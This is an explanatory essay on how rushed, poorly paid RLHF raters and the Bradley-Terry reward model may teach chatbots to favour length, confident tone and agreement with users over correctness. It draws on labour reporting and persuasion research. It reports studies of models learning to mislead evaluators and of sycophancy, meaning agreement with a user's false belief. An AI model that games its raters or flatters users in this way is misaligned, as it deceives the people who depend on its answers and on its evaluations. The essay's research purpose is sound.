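# Rushed Preference Raters and Superficial Signals in Reward Models

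## From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters, compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict the raters' picks, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. RLHF suits qualities that people recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, and it relies on judging an answer being easier than composing one. But checking whether an answer is correct can take much longer than reading it, and a rater with little time or pay may go by features visible at a glance, such as how long the answer is, how sure it sounds, or whether it agrees with the person who asked. If raters' picks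 favor these features, the language model may too.

Suppose a user asks in which year Norway became independent of Sweden. Answer A is just "1905." Answer B is a paragraph that gives the year as 1814, with details about the assembly at Eidsvoll that signed the constitution on 17 May, the date Norwegians still celebrate. Answer B is wrong, although most of its details are true. The constitution does date from 1814, but Norway entered a union with Sweden later that year and left it only in 1905. A rater who knows the history, or spends two minutes looking it up, picks A. A rater who does neither sees a bare number and an orderly, dated story, and may well pick B.

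The rater's pick becomes a preference label, a record that B beat A on this prompt. The label doesn't show why the rater chose B or whether they looked anything up, and it usually doesn't show how strong the preference was. Nathan Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* explains that rating interfaces often offer a graded scale (an early one at Anthropic had eight points and no tie), but almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A hesitant guess then counts the same as a confident judgment.

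### From picks to scores

The second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The standard way to get numbers out of picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The formula sets

P(raters pick B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a larger lead for B means a larger chance that B wins. Turned around, it gives the lead that corresponds to any given chance p:

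r(B) − r(A) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of raters pick B, the lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At 75% it is about 1.10, and at 90% about 2.20.

The reward model is trained on individual picks, not on the 60% figure itself. For each pick, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer. When six picks in ten go to B, the average penalty for a lead of d is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d)), where σ(d) is the formula above. This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d ≈ 0.41. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

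In the Norwegian example, suppose four raters in ten look up the date and pick A, while the other six do not and pick B. The wrong answer then gets a lead of 0.41. The lead would be the same if all ten had checked carefully and six had found B more useful for some good reason, because the formula has no term for why raters chose as they did. Lambert objects more broadly that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own psychology. The classical theorem that justifies giving each option one number assumes stable and consistent preferences, but he argues that raters' preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular at high complexity.

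Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot, which the technical literature calls the policy because training changes its distribution over possible answers. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes the policy toward high scores relative to that penalty. An alternative, best-of-N, avoids the computation needed for this training by drawing N answers from the unchanged policy and keeping the one with the highest score.

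One label about Norway changes almost nothing in the trained model, but many thousands of labels with the same leaning can change it a good deal. The model learns the features that the reward model scores highly in answers like B, namely the paragraph format, the supporting dates and the assured tone, rather than a belief that Norway left Sweden in 1814. It then uses those features to answer questions about tax or chemistry that no rater saw.

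### Three rewards

Much confusion about RLHF comes from using "reward" for three different things, which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes. True correctness is what developers want when a question has a right answer. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which is too expensive for training at scale. Rater approval is what an individual person accepts in the time available. Predicted approval is the reward model's estimate of what raters would approve, and it takes little enough compute to calculate for every answer the policy writes.

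In a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, ten students had ten minutes each to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as truly correct if it passed every test in the benchmark, 34 on average. In a pilot study, the students mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in that approved any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The stand-in correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the students correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49, so their approval followed the two-test check more closely than it followed correctness. The exact values deserve little weight because they come from a few students, one small model of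 that period (DeepSeek-Coder-7B), and a simple rule rather than a trained reward model.

A wrong answer can get a high score in two ways. Raters may have approved it, as the hurried six did with answer B, or the reward model may have failed to predict that they would reject it. The second can happen even when every rater checks everything. If the longer answers in the collection happen to be correct more often, the reward model may learn to reward length itself and score a long wrong answer highly. Paying raters more would not prevent this, because they made no mistakes.

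Raters also judge more than correctness. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, and his example is a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish. The worry about rushed rating is clearest when an answer contains claims that are true or false. Even then, the question matters. Wen and colleagues asked whether an output was correct, whereas a rater in a preference task is typically asked the looser question of which answer is better, and may reasonably give some credit to clarity.

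### When a preference for length is a mistake

A superficial signal is a feature of an answer that a rater can see without checking the content, and that both right and wrong answers can have. Examples include length, formatting, confident tone, fluency and agreement with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, similarly define agreement as how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, whether or not that stance is true. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false stance, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count.

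Length needs the same care, because extra text often carries information, such as a worked step, a warning, or an exception to the rule. In one of Lambert's teaching examples, the answer "Paris." loses to a reply that adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. Someone planning a trip could want those details, but someone filling in a form would not, and the added date is another claim for a rater to check. Preferring the longer answer is an error only when the extra text adds nothing or hides a mistake, as the story about Eidsvoll does. So a finding that raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time is not, by itself, evidence of error. It becomes evidence when the two answers have the same content, or when someone has separately established which is right.

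A hurried rater who picks the longer answer may do better than chance if longer answers in the pool are right more often. But training on those picks directly increases the length of answers, whether or not they improve, and length then becomes a poor guide to the quality of the new answers.

### What would have to be shown

The claim that rushed rating makes chatbots wordy, overconfident and flattering involves three steps: working conditions affect raters' judgments, those judgments affect the reward model, and the reward model affects the trained model.

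The claim about working conditions needs evidence that the people who supply preference labels for large models work under tight time limits, or at pay rates that make checking answers not worth their time. Workers' testimony and logged working times are relevant, but the documents that would settle the question are mostly private. According to Lambert, laboratories and the vendors that hire raters agree on detailed instructions for every task, which outsiders normally never see.

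To test whether rushing makes raters favor superficial signals, researchers have to hold correctness fixed while they vary the length or tone of the answers. They also have to vary the raters' time or pay, because unhurried raters might have the same preferences. Wen and colleagues gave everyone three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, so their study can show what raters miss under a time limit, but not how much of that is due to the limit.

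For rushed raters to pass a superficial signal on to a reward model, its score must rise with the signal when correctness does not, and the labels must cause the rise. Shapira and colleagues prove that only comparisons between an answer with the signal and an answer without it can make the average scores of the two groups differ. Comparing two answers that both agree with the user, for example, does not affect whether agreement scores higher than correction. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give any answer any score, and they list both as limitations. Real reward models are finite networks that extrapolate from one answer to another, so they can also learn a preference that no comparison contained.

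To show that training made a chatbot rely more on a superficial signal, researchers need to compare its answers to the same prompts before and after training, and find more of the signal afterwards without a matching gain in correctness. They also need to show that the reward caused the change. Shapira and colleagues complain that earlier evidence on sycophancy is mostly observational and often leaves unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or both caused the increase.

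Any of the links between raters' working conditions and a chatbot's behavior can hold while another fails. Patient, well-paid raters could still enjoy flattery, in which case a chatbot's flattery would not be evidence of their working conditions. Developers can also deliberately keep raters' preferences from shaping the model, for instance by subtracting points for length.

### Where human comparisons still enter training

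Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The course lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* divides it into instruction tuning, preference tuning by RLHF, and reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program checks the result. Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that grade answers, often against a written rubric.

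*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, gives the most explicit recent account of this process. Microsoft AI trained three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then merged them. Human comparisons enter mainly through the helpfulness and safety specialist, whose reward model learned only from human preference data supplied by raters at several vendors. The raters scored each of several answers from 1 to 5, and the reward for an answer is the probability that it would get a 5. This calculation differs from Bradley-Terry but depends on raters in the same way.

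Other checks also help determine the reward. When a prompt contains constraints, such as a word limit, the checks on those constraints come first and the reward model's score complements them. When safety is at stake, an answer that breaks policy gets the minimum reward regardless of the reward model's score. Microsoft AI had reason for this precaution, because in an audit the reward model gave a score of 3 or higher to 87.8% of the answers that broke policy.

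Microsoft's developers report using human preferences to limit verbosity, which complicates the simple account in which human raters' choices encourage it. The pressure toward longer answers and more styling came from the AI judges' rubrics. To counter it, the developers used the reward model trained on human choices, together with an automatic penalty for unusual lengths. They had first adjusted the human data for known biases, and they give no figures for how much each measure contributed.

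OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists information that users or "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate among the training data, but does not describe the trainers' tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers diverse datasets and reinforcement learning in its account of data and training, but does not mention human comparisons there. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the European Union's AI Act, adds that OpenAI and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that interactions with products such as ChatGPT may be used in training, subject to users' settings. Preference labels could fall into either category. The summary's form covers where data came from but not how it was used in training, so the lack of any mention of preference labels is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped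 using them.

Anthropic describes the practice more directly but reveals no more about its scale. ConductAtlas, a site that compares clauses in companies' published documents, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes workers from outside platforms helping through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic kept a section on crowd workers in its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers a risk report on the company's human feedback platforms, gives some idea of the volume of contractor work. It is not public how many of those chats ended in a choice between two answers.

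In these passages, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many comparisons went into a model, how long raters had for each, what they were paid, or how much the resulting score counted relative to the other rewards. Microsoft AI describes the technical process in detail but leaves out the raters' side of it. Lambert calls preference data collection "the most opaque part of the modern post-training pipeline" and adds that vendor contracts often forbid labs from releasing the data they bought. In 2022, OpenAI published the full instructions it gave raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It later deleted them, but Lambert hosts a recovered copy.

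## Timers, pay and instructions in rating work

Outsiders learn about raters' time and pay from raters who talk to reporters, leaked instructions, unions, and the companies' replies. These accounts can establish that a condition, such as a short time limit, existed at a given firm and date, especially when a document supports them. They can't establish how the condition affected the preference labels, because a rater who had three minutes for an answer doesn't know how she would have judged it with thirty, and usually doesn't learn how her judgment was used.

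### Deadlines

Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, gave an early and detailed account of work on Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. For Bloomberg, Alba interviewed six people who worked on Google contracts for outside firms. Appen and Accenture were among the firms that supplied such workers. Documents obtained by Bloomberg gave deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing answers, though the typical deadline may have been longer. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who spoke under his own name, had written to Congress in May 2023 that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

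Most of the others stayed anonymous, and they had reason to. In June 2023 Appen dismissed six contract staff working for Google, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging they were dismissed because of Stackhouse's letter, and got their jobs back that same month. Fortune (2025) covered a similar complaint against GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies Google with raters, over the dismissal of a task lead who had raised pay issues.

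Accounts from GlobalLogic's raters resemble those from Appen's two years earlier. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes a September 2025 Guardian investigation that describes tight deadlines and fast-changing guidelines. One rater felt pressured to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She said she pictured someone who had just been diagnosed, sitting in a car and googling what she was editing.

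*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the best available source on how common this is. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a branch of the Communications Workers of America, and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and held 15 longer interviews. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through workers' networks between April and July. The union released the results on 30 September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

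This way of recruiting probably attracted people with grievances. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* told prospective respondents that the results would support organizations working "to build worker power". A random sample would have been hard to draw in any case, since there is no public list of these workers. According to an estimate in The Nation (2025), up to 12,000 of them work on Google projects alone. The survey was also open to content moderators and data labelers, provided they had done the work in the United States within the past six months. Its percentages describe 160 people in various jobs, only some of whom compare chatbot answers.

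About 69% of the sample, or some 110 people, worked to an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those 110, and so at least a third of the whole sample, thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The complaint was far from universal, even though the sample probably leans toward dissatisfied workers. But the interviews show that some vendors take the estimates very seriously. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, described checking facts all day with five minutes a task, under close monitoring. Another worker recalled a manager telling the team, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance raters, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

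More than 60% of respondents said they had skipped or escalated a task because the time was too short, and 33% said they did so every week. A rater who skips a task gives no label, so time pressure sometimes leads to missing judgments rather than bad ones. The next person to take the task may know more about the subject, or may just care less about getting it wrong. AWU-CWA and TechEquity did not track the tasks, so they can't tell which happened.

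### How much time is left for checking

If a rater reads 240 words a minute, an assumed speed, and each answer is 500 words long, reading one answer takes roughly 2 minutes 5 seconds and reading two takes 4 minutes 10 seconds. Here is the time left under three timers. The first two lengths appear in raters' accounts, and the third is a longer one for comparison.

| Timer | Left after reading one answer | Left after reading two answers |
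|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 55 seconds | None: time runs out 220 words into the second answer |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes 55 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes 55 seconds | 10 minutes 50 seconds |

Looking up one claim, such as the year of Norway's independence, might take two minutes. On the 15-minute timer, a rater comparing two answers could then read both and check five claims, which may well be enough to find the mistake that matters. On the five-minute timer, the rater could not finish checking one claim. The three-minute timer is too short even for reading both answers, although it leaves almost a minute after reading if the task has only one answer.

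These figures are generous because they leave out the prompt, the instructions and any written justification. But many answers are shorter than 500 words, and a rater who knows the subject may spot a false claim while reading. A rater could also stop reading at the first serious error. Good judgment is therefore still possible within a five-minute limit, but it depends on what the rater already knows or on the error being obvious.

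### Pay, and what an overrun costs

Alba found contractors earning as little as $14 an hour in 2023. Tangermann gives $16 to $21 for GlobalLogic's American raters in 2025. In the union survey, median pay was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours. Full-time employees in that survey had a median of $21, so part-timers lower the overall median. Some assignments in 2026 have reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. The often-quoted $2 an hour that Time reported in January 2023 was paid to laborers in Kenya for making ChatGPT less toxic, which may not have involved comparing answers.

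Raters have a reason to hurry when going over a time limit has consequences for them. Low hourly pay alone doesn't give them one, since a rater on $15 an hour with no time limit earns the same whether or not she looks up a date.

A rater at Telus, another vendor on Google projects, said raters there were paid only for a task's estimated time. She gave the example of moderating a YouTube video that could last three hours, with five minutes allotted to the task. If she took ten minutes, she got paid for five. At $15 an hour, that is $1.25 for ten minutes' work, or $7.50 an hour. The former Outlier worker said the rule was harsher on some projects there. A task could have a one-hour maximum, and if the rater exceeded it, the task expired and the whole hour went unpaid. Under that rule, a rater who still doubts one claim at minute 55 can submit a guess and get paid, or keep checking and risk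 losing the hour's pay.

Higher wages don't reduce the pressure to finish before a task expires. Under the same expiry rule, a rater earning $50 an hour has more than three times as much to lose at minute 55 as one earning $15.

The practice seems to have continued after the 2025 survey. In an article that cites revenue figures for June 2026, the Turkish news site bianet interviewed a communications specialist it calls Victoria, who worked for a talent broker on a contract for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she lost the pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her billable time fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. She left after a little over two months. bianet does not name the lab or the broker, so nobody can check her account against theirs. The article also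 quotes a consultant for Yandex who earned less than such brokers pay but had two years of steady work under team leaders he trusted, until the project ended without notice.

Unpaid waiting reduces earnings further. In the union survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% got paid for such time. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their real hourly pay, 16 believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South that put unpaid time at 7.8 of 22.7 weekly hours. The article also describes an Outlier worker in India whose job was to compare two answers. bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid queue time, and that workers are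 suing its competitor Surge AI over alleged wage theft.

Unpaid waiting might push a rater to take every available task and finish it quickly, before someone else takes the next one. It might also make her careful, because she would lose the job if she were suspended. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Which effect is stronger probably varies by vendor and by rater.

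### What the instructions ask raters to check

The leaked Bard instructions matter more than the timers in one respect, because they state how little checking the job required. Raters had to judge whether an answer was helpful, based on qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence, and make sure it did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". But they were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and were told, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

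One worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines called the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor for that question. This is defensible, since someone who asks who Michael Jackson is has little use for the release date, and an answer with one wrong year may still be the better of two. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected that the approach seemed likely to produce tools that give wrong details that look correct. Her worry is strongest where a rater would have to look something up to know whether an error is minor. Another example in the same instructions concerned evidence for the right dose of Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where an error could matter a great deal to the reader.

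Raters who followed these instructions correctly would sometimes approve answers with mistakes. This problem is separate from haste, because the same guidelines would let a rater with an hour to spare stop after a quick search.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters who lacked critical expertise to pass specialized Gemini answers to someone better informed, but from late 2024 it encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. In an answer about bladder cancer, a generalist will tend to understand the structure, the tone and the plain sentences around the technical claims. If her rating then counts as a judgment of the whole answer, its medical content gains or loses credit for reasons unrelated to medicine. Developers can avoid this if they know which parts she rated, but it isn't public whether they have that information.

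Lack of expertise comes up in most of the accounts. Alba's contractors judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, and the raters in the Guardian's investigation had to verify claims about architecture and astrophysics. In the union survey, 87% regularly get tasks they have not had adequate training for, though "regularly" is a loose word. The breakdown is 20% several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month. Some complaints are about reviewers and managers. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had a response marked down by a reviewer without that expertise, and managers suggested doing more tasks to raise the average instead of dealing with the appeal.

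Instructions can also work against superficial signals. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to describe an OpenAI project in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays the reporting of Cox's outlet, 404 Media, a reviewer summarizes what the user wanted, then critiques several candidate answers and rates them from one to seven. OpenAI wants this work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, with fewer emojis and more restrained language. A rater can spot an emoji in a second, so a short timer would hardly affect that part of the job. Noticing that an answer flatters a user is harder, and noticing that it endorses a false belief requires knowing that the belief is false.

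### Raters who stopped judging

A week later Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. His sources were internal documents and three anonymous contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, a company that recruits raters for AI labs. According to one document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors knew of people who had been removed for using AI, and one said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

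In the documents, people who review other contractors' work were instructed not to use AI detectors, on the grounds that they are unreliable, and not to tell contractors what had raised suspicion. Finishing very quickly was one of the warning signs. So speed could count against a worker on these projects, unlike at the vendors that pressed raters to work faster.

These accounts leave unclear how much of the AI use affected raters' choices between answers and how much went into written comments. If raters did let a chatbot choose, the label records the chatbot's choice, and Microsoft AI found that AI judges can favor longer answers too.

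A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox about sabotaging the work, either by giving "zero attention to the results" and choosing at random or by picking the worst answer. This contractor did not complain to Cox of a short timer, so the case is weak evidence about rushed rating. It is still useful for comparison, because random and deliberately bad choices affect a reward model differently than a lazy preference for length does.

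If 90% of careful raters prefer the correct answer of a pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a reward lead of 2.20. If a fifth of the raters choose at random, the correct answer's share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, and its lead falls to 1.52. If that fifth deliberately picks the worse answer, and recognizes it as reliably as the careful raters do, the share is 74% and the lead is 1.05. Random and deliberately wrong raters both weaken the preference, but neither group pushes the reward model toward long or confident answers as such.

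Now suppose that fifth always takes the longer answer, and consider pairs on which careful raters split evenly. Random choices would leave these pairs at 50%, but choosing by length moves the longer answer to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%, a lead of 0.41. This happens on every such pair, so the reward model can learn a consistent preference for length. The contractor doubted that sabotage made much difference with hundreds of others rating too, but adding raters dilutes only random choices, not a habit that many raters share.

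### What the companies say

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models for the work, and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation in May 2025, Appen did not respond to Alba, and Accenture would not discuss client work. In 2023 Google disputed the claim by Stackhouse and others that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long, but in its quoted replies it did not dispute the three-minute deadlines. It also said that it was "simply not the employer" of these workers, and that suppliers set their pay, hours and tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Google gave a similar answer after a round of layoffs that many of the workers blamed on their complaints about pay, saying that GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' conditions. The survey accounts suggest that clients do have some influence, since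 the Digitive manager wanted faster times in order to win a Google project.

Google also said in 2023 that some worried contractors may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, and that accuracy had other safeguards. This could be a good answer, since a developer can reasonably collect separate ratings for style and correctness, and a style rater who ignores a wrong date does no harm if something else catches it. But the Bard guidelines asked raters to watch for inaccurate information as well as rate helpfulness, so at least some of them had both jobs.

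Google's most important reply is that such ratings "don’t directly impact the output of our models". It told the Guardian nearly the same thing in 2025, adding that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work. If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, they never reach a reward model, and rushed labels from these workers are much less of a concern. Raters' preferences could still influence which version of a product Google releases, but choosing among a few finished versions optimizes for length or tone far less strongly than training does.

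The word "directly" makes the statement hard to interpret, though. In RLHF, ratings train a reward model rather than the chatbot itself, so Google's statement could be true even of ratings it uses for training. In the 2023 statement, Google also said it collected ratings on a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". The raters can't settle the question, since they told Alba they did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went.

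The vendors probably have the records that would show whether haste changes the ratings. The Telus rater says her software, RatersHub, times each task. Someone with access to the records could compare quick and slow judgments of the same answers. Outside researchers have had to log rating times in their own studies.

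## Why raters fall back on appearance when checking is costly

A rater who skips a check she could have made may be acting sensibly. Checking takes her time, and most of the benefit of a right label goes to the developer. She gains from checking only if

gain in accuracy × value to her of a right label > value of the time spent

Suppose a rater could earn $18 an hour on other tasks. Eight minutes of checking then costs her $2.40. If she picks the right answer 60% of the time after just reading and 85% of the time after checking, then checking is worth her time only if a right label is worth more than $2.40 / 0.25 = $9.60 to her. At the same rate, a whole ten-minute task pays $3.

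The value of a right label to a rater can include pride in the work, concern for whoever will read the answer, and the wish not to get caught. If a reviewer rechecks one label in twenty and always recognizes a wrong one, getting caught must cost the rater 20 × $9.60 = $192 before checking pays. That is nearly eleven hours' pay, so fear of losing her job could be enough to make her check, but fear of losing a small bonus would not.

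In practice, reviewers often can't tell that a label is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who weighs pay against effort when deciding what share of her pairs to judge carefully, a decision the company can't observe. They estimate how many of a rater's labels an expert would have to recheck to tell whether she was fully careful or partly careless. On three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions, because most pairs were close calls. They point out that a company that could afford this much expert time could hire the experts to do the rating.

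Checking costs less for a rater who knows the subject. If she can settle the same question in one minute, she gives up 30 cents, so checking pays once a right label is worth $1.20 to her. All of this assumes she can decide how long to spend. On hourly pay with a hard timer, she may have no choice, because reading the answers can use up nearly all the time.

### Length

Psychologists studied people in a similar position in persuasion experiments long before chatbots. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) described two routes to persuasion, one in which people think carefully about the arguments and one in which they respond to cues in the situation, such as who is speaking. The elaboration likelihood model, which grew out of this work, predicts that people think carefully only when they have both the motivation and the ability.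 Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar, but it describes the less careful route more narrowly, as the use of simple rules that people learn from experience.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) tested the role of motivation by showing undergraduates a magazine ad under conditions that made the product matter to them either a lot or a little. The ad gave strong or weak arguments, and its endorsers were either sports celebrities or average citizens. Argument quality had more effect on the students' attitudes when the product mattered to them, and the endorsers had more effect when it didn't.

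Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested the role of ability, using message length as the cue. They had 120 psychology students list what they knew about environmental preservation and what they had done about it. One or two weeks later, each student read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and each ran to about 160 words or about half that, with essentially the same information at both lengths.

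The students who had listed the least agreed more with the long versions than the short ones. On a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the speaker, they averaged about 5.4 after the long versions and 3.9 after the short ones. The students who had listed the most averaged 3.5 and 3.4. The least-informed students agreed most with the long, weak message (5.9) and least with the short, strong one (3.6), while the best-informed students agreed more with the short, strong message (4.0) than the long, weak one (2.9).

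These averages come from only 8 to 14 readers per version at each level of knowledge, and the overall interaction between length and knowledge was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured knowledge instead of assigning it, so the groups may have differed in interest too. But Wood and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

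The least-informed students could recognize a good argument, rating the strong ones at about 10.5 out of 15 for validity and the weak ones at 6.4, much as the other students did. But their opinions on preservation didn't follow those ratings. This may matter for how developers word rating tasks, since "which answer is better?" is closer to asking for an overall opinion than to asking whether the reasons are valid.

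### Confidence and ease of reading

People also tend to infer knowledge from confidence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning his estimates roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and in the last two his confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought he was.

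Ease of reading can affect judgments of truth even when it has nothing to do with the content. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in easy-to-read colors such as blue and red, and others were in paler colors such as yellow. Students judged the paler statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the clearer ones true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and came from the color of the text, so it may not extend to smooth prose.

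*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) found in three experiments that readers judged the writers of needlessly complex texts to be less intelligent. In one experiment, according to Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent*, the researchers replaced every word of nine or more letters in a sociology dissertation abstract with a shorter one from a thesaurus, and 35 Stanford undergraduates rated the author. So if hurried raters reward style, they may well favor plain, orderly sentences over ornate ones. Plain sentences are easier to check, though they can be just as wrong.

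### When appearance is good evidence

Relying on these cues can be rational. Suppose someone is right half the time, and sounds sure in 80% of the cases where he is right and 40% of those where he is wrong. When he sounds sure, he is right two times in three, so a listener who trusts his tone does better than chance. But if a chatbot sounds sure 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, a listener can't use its tone to judge its answers.

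A useful cue also makes checking less worthwhile. If going by tone raises the rater's accuracy from 60% to 70%, checking adds only 15 more points, so it is worth doing only if a right label is worth more than $16 to her. Raters may therefore check least when appearance has been a good guide, and may be slow to notice when it no longer is.

People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. They normally rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, and *Reversing the Truth Effect* attributes this to experience, because statements that are easy to process tend to be true in daily life. The paper's three experiments changed that relationship in a learning phase, and the effect reversed. In the third, participants who had learned that statements in easy-to-read colors tended to be false applied the lesson to statements that were easy to process because they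 had seen them before. Raters might adjust in the same way if they found out which polished answers were wrong, but they usually get no such feedback.

Some people distrust strong confidence even without training. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisors can also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they vary it more from one prediction to the next. A group of raters may therefore include some who reward an assured tone and others who penalize it.

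Length can also be a valid sign of quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) links much of its raters' preference for better outputs to length, but cautions that this may not be a bias, because the better outputs in its data also tended to be longer.

### How hurry differs from carelessness

If raters rely on appearance when checking takes too much effort, then less time or lower stakes should make superficial signals count for more in their choices and correctness count for less. Ordinary carelessness would have a different effect. Suppose careful raters choose as in the second column below, and hurrying makes 40% of their judgments careless. Those careless judgments might be random, or they might favor the longer answer whenever the lengths differ. The percentages are invented for illustration.

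| Pair of answers | Careful raters | 40% coin flips | 40% take the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, one right: share picking the right one | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Equally correct, one longer: share picking the longer one | 55% | 53% | 73% |
| Short and right against long and wrong: share picking the right one | 75% | 65% | 45% |

Raters who flip a coin pull every share toward 50%. Raters who pick the longer answer move the second row's share away from 50% and the third row's below 50%. Both kinds of careless rater produce the same share in the first row, so a study that measures only accuracy on answers of equal length can't distinguish them.

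Two experiments by the psychologists Windschitl and Krizan separated sound, shortcut and random judgments, though in a task other than preference rating. Participants estimated their chances of winning hypothetical raffles in which they and other players held various numbers of tickets. The correct method is to compare one's own tickets with the total. Under time pressure, participants relied more on a shortcut, comparing their tickets with those of the strongest rival. This supports the idea that hurry pushes people toward shortcuts, but the experiments did not test whether it makes them prefer long or confident answers.

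### Why a shared leaning matters more than random mistakes

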